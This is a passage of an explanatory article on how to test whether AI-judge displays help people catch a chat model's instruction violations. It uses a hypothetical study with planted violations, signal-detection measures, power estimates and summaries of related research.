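|---|---|---|
| The judge misread the draft | It missed the visitor statistics in the fourth paragraph | This verdict only |
| The judge misread the instruction | It treats "formal" as forbidding any use of "you" | The wording of the instruction, and every verdict based on it |
| The writer has changed their mind | One metaphor now seems fine | The instruction, from this turn on |
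| The writer accepts the violation | The pragmatic boss can live with the opening | Nothing, but the warning should stop |

If OnGoal treated all of these as errors by the judge, it would correct the judge wrongly in the last two cases. A writer who kept dismissing warnings near a deadline could train the judge to approve almost anything, and the marks would turn green without any change in the drafts. Having the writer pick a reason from a short menu would avoid this but add one click. The interface could also show the judge's original verdict beside the writer's decision, so that the writer can find the opening they chose to accept if the pragmatic boss sends the article back.

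## Testing whether a display helps

To test whether a display helps people catch violations, a design team needs to know in advance which replies break which instructions, and then score people against that answer key. The OnGoal study and the one by Karny and colleagues had no such key, because both measured results with the display's own verdicts or scores.

### Building the test

In the test, people first check finished drafts for violations, then use the chat model to repair a faulty draft. The team randomly assigns each person to the display or to a plain chat that lists the same instructions. Without that list, the display group might do better only because the display reminded them of the instructions.

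Suppose the team asks each person to check eight drafts of the Lisbon article against six instructions, which makes 48 checks. The instructions shouldn't conflict, because if they did, the right answers would be a matter of opinion. The team could keep the pragmatic boss's three demands and add a word limit, a ban on prices and a requirement to end with a packing list.

The team plants a violation by editing a compliant draft so that it breaks one instruction. It might delete the visitor statistics, add a metaphor or make only the last two paragraphs chatty. Some violations should be omissions, which the highlighting experiments didn't test. The compliant drafts need harmless edits of about the same size, or people might notice the editing instead of the violation. Two editors then separately judge all 48 checks, and the team replaces any they disagree about.

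Suppose 12 checks are violations and 36 are compliant, with two of the eight drafts following every instruction. The team then makes some of the display's marks wrong on purpose. Three violations get a green mark, and six compliant checks get a red one. That many false warnings is realistic. Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, tested an automated auditor on custom instructions that people had posted on Reddit. It flagged possible deviations in 86.4% of conversations, and human reviewers confirmed 22.2% of those as material violations. (Some of the rest may have been real but minor.)

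The team should vary which checks have incorrect marks from person to person, so that it can compare how people judge the same passage with a correct mark, an incorrect mark and no mark.

The share of violations in a test also affects how people behave. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the AI less after seeing more errors. A quarter of the checks in the Lisbon test are violations, probably more than in everyday use, so people may be warier than usual. A second version with fewer violations would show how much this matters.

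In the second part, each person has 15 minutes to repair a draft with four planted violations. Two editors who don't know which interface the person used then score the final article. The display's own judge can't score the article fairly, because someone who keeps editing until every mark turns green will get a perfect score from it whether or not the article complies.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
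|---|---|
| Violations found | Share of the 12 violations that the person objects to |
| False alarms | Share of the 36 compliant checks that the person objects to |
| Reliance on wrong marks | Difference between the two groups on checks where the mark is wrong |
| Time | Minutes per draft, and minutes spent on the repair |
| Final compliance | Number of instructions the repaired article follows, according to the editors |

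Participants should also point to the problem when they object, so that lucky guesses don't count. A small payment for each correct judgment would discourage careless clicking, as long as they are also paid for leaving compliant text alone.

### Finding more violations or objecting more often

A *hit* is an objection to text that breaks an instruction, and a *false alarm* is an objection to text that follows it. Suppose the first part of the test gives these results:

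| | Plain chat | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |

The display group found half as many violations again. But people can raise their hit rate just by objecting more often, and someone who objects to everything finds every violation. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say that one of them is present. Its measure of that ability, called *sensitivity*, is

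$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. If someone objects equally often to violations and compliant text, *d*′ is zero. For the two groups,

$$d'_{\text{plain}} = 0 - (-1.28) = 1.28 \qquad d'_{\text{display}} = 0.67 - (-0.84) \approx 1.52$$

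Sensitivity rises only a little. If it had stayed at 1.28 while false alarms rose to 20%, the hit rate would still have reached 67%. So about 17 points of the 25-point increase in hit rate come from people objecting more readily, and only about 8 from their telling violations and compliant text apart more accurately.

Objecting more often can still be worthwhile if missed violations are serious. Suppose 10 of 100 checks involve violations. The group with the display would find 7.5 of them, compared with 5 for the group without it, but would make 18 needless objections rather than 9. Its overall accuracy would be 79.5%, compared with 86%. The display would still be worth using if missing a violation is at least 3.6 times as bad as a needless objection, which is plausible for a writer with a demanding boss.

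In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind in AI judges. Five models audited restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's criteria. When the recommendation came with a detailed account of how it had been checked, the judges' false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their sensitivity did not fall (2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it), so they could still tell good recommendations from bad as well as before, but they were more likely to reject good ones. Accuracy alone would have suggested that they had become worse at telling them apart.

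*z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, and a careful person may well have no false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognize AI teammates, uses a standard correction for this, adding 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to each total. Someone who finds all 12 violations with no false alarms then has a hit rate of 12.5/13, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/37, and a *d*′ of about 4.

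### What the wrong marks reveal

Sensitivity pools all the checks, so it doesn't show why people objected more often. The deliberately wrong marks do. The same hypothetical results could break down like this:

| Type of check | Number | Objections, plain chat | Objections, display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, marked red | 9 | 50% | 90% |
| Violation, wrongly marked green | 3 | 50% | 30% |
| Compliant, marked green | 30 | 10% | 8% |
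| Compliant, wrongly marked red | 6 | 10% | 80% |

(The plain-chat group sees no marks, so its rates don't depend on them.)

In this case, the display group is following the marks rather than becoming more suspicious in general. This helps when the marks are right but hurts when they are wrong. People found fewer of the violations that the display missed than they would have with no display.

If the team had tested only correct marks, it would have seen a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. The resulting *d*′ of 2.69 would have made the display look very effective.

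Someone who objected to every red mark and nothing else would have a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, for a *d*′ of 1.64. The display group scored 1.52, so its members would have done slightly better by following the marks without reading the article. A useful display should help people score above 1.64, because they can read the text and correct the judge's mistakes.

### How *d*′ can change a study's conclusion

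Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems. They recruited high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The last column below is calculated from the group averages:

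| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 46% | 25% | 0.57 |

People who saw the model's full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments for and against the answer, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments improved this ability. Those who saw the full reasoning were more willing to accept an answer, so they rejected fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. The arguments for and against are still the better choice for a display meant to expose violations, because people who saw them rejected more wrong answers than any other group.

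Each group made only about 100 judgments of each kind, so even the largest difference in *d*′ could be due to chance.

### How many people the test needs

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\Delta^2}$$

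where Δ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The displays tested by Karny and colleagues had an effect of 0.36. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 120 people per group, or 240 in all. If *d*′ has a standard deviation of about 0.65 from person to person, the hypothetical gain from 1.28 to 1.52 is an effect of about this size.

With 10 people per group, as in the OnGoal study, a test can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Few changes to an interface have effects that large. A small study can still show how people use a display and where they get confused, but the display may have a worthwhile effect even if the study finds no difference in violations caught.

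Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. An effect size of 0.2 requires almost 400 people per group, and true effects may often be small, because published estimates tend to be too high.

A baseline can reduce the number of people needed. Karny and colleagues had everyone complete a first session without the display and used those results to adjust for differences in ability. The Lisbon test could begin by giving everyone a few unmarked drafts. If baseline scores correlate at 0.5 with later scores, the team needs about 25% fewer people, or roughly 90 per group.

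Before starting, the team should write down its main measure and its rules for excluding participants. Otherwise, with five measures and several kinds of mark, it could pick whichever comparison happened to look good.

### Planted errors in maths solutions

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest tests with planted errors. The analysis covered 125 students, who each checked ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. Nine solutions contained an error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step, and one was correct. Students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the faulty step.

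The interactive formats showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, much as OnGoal lists instructions beside a chat. They also showed each quantity in its own colour.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
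| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats significantly improved accuracy compared with ordinary text. None of the differences in time between individual formats was significant.

The study is a good model because the same solutions appeared in every format, the researchers knew where each error was, and students had to find it. Its main weakness is that 90% of the solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any format. With only one correct solution per student, the study can barely measure false alarms, so *d*′ can't show how much of the improvement came from students being more willing to call a solution wrong.

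Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every student to see all nine types of error, and adding nine correct solutions would have made the session too long. They could instead have given each student five errors and five correct solutions, and varied which types of error each student saw.

The results for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because people can't locate an error just by objecting to everything. But the paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, faulty steps and time. Three different measures are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least some of these figures are probably copying errors.

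### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

A display can also fail because its explanations make wrong verdicts sound right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of *error verifiability*, which is whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

They sort a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They then calculate how often a rater who sees the explanation judges the answers in each group correctly, and average the four results:

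$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, easy}} + v_{\text{right, hard}} + v_{\text{wrong, easy}} + v_{\text{wrong, hard}}\right)$$

"Easy" answers are those the rater judged correctly without the explanation. A perfect score is 1. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5, because they judge every right answer correctly but miss every wrong one. They score 0.5 even if the model is usually right, whereas ordinary accuracy would then give them a high score.

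Zhu and colleagues used three AI models as raters and found that more accurate models did not generally give more useful explanations. On one set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1-8B answered 78% of questions correctly and scored 0.80 for verifiability, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% correctly and scored 0.57. The difference was greatest for wrong answers that the raters had accepted when shown no explanation. Llama's explanations led the raters to reject 60% of these answers, while DeepSeek's led them to reject only 7%. Strong models may get only the harder questions wrong, which could make their errors harder to spot regardless of the explanation.

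Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on harder maths problems, where it was one of the more accurate models and had the highest verifiability. In all eight comparisons in the paper's detailed results, verifiability was 0.05 to 0.13 higher in the final model than in the initial one, although the paper also concludes that further training after a model's initial training leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse. The comparison between models therefore supports the main finding better than the training results do.

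In a small test, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. They were already good at the task, so the explanations could not help them much.

The same measure would work in the Lisbon test. Zhu and colleagues allow the two judgments to come from different raters, so the plain-chat group's majority verdict could determine which checks are easy or hard. The display group's results would then show whether the marks and explanations help with the violations that most people miss. The measure doesn't separate sensitivity from readiness to object, so the team would still need *d*′.

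### Signs that a display is failing

A team that looks only at average results can easily miss some failures. For example, Coscia and colleagues describe an OnGoal user who relied on the marks and checked in only when a problem appeared. To detect this habit, the team can plant an unrelated error, such as a repeated paragraph, where the display highlights nothing.

| Sign | What to look for in the test | What to try |
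|---|---|---|
| People agree with wrong marks | They miss more violations under a wrong green mark than plain-chat users miss in the same passages | Show the quoted words before the verdict |
| People ignore the marks | They find no more of the violations marked red than plain-chat users do | Reduce false warnings, then make the remaining ones more prominent |
| People stop reading unmarked text | Fewer of them report the repeated paragraph | Let them read the draft once before the marks appear |
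| People object to everything | False alarms rise even where the mark is green | Show fewer doubtful warnings |
| People add nothing to the marks | Their *d*′ is no higher than that of someone who obeys every mark | Make it easier to compare the instruction with the text |
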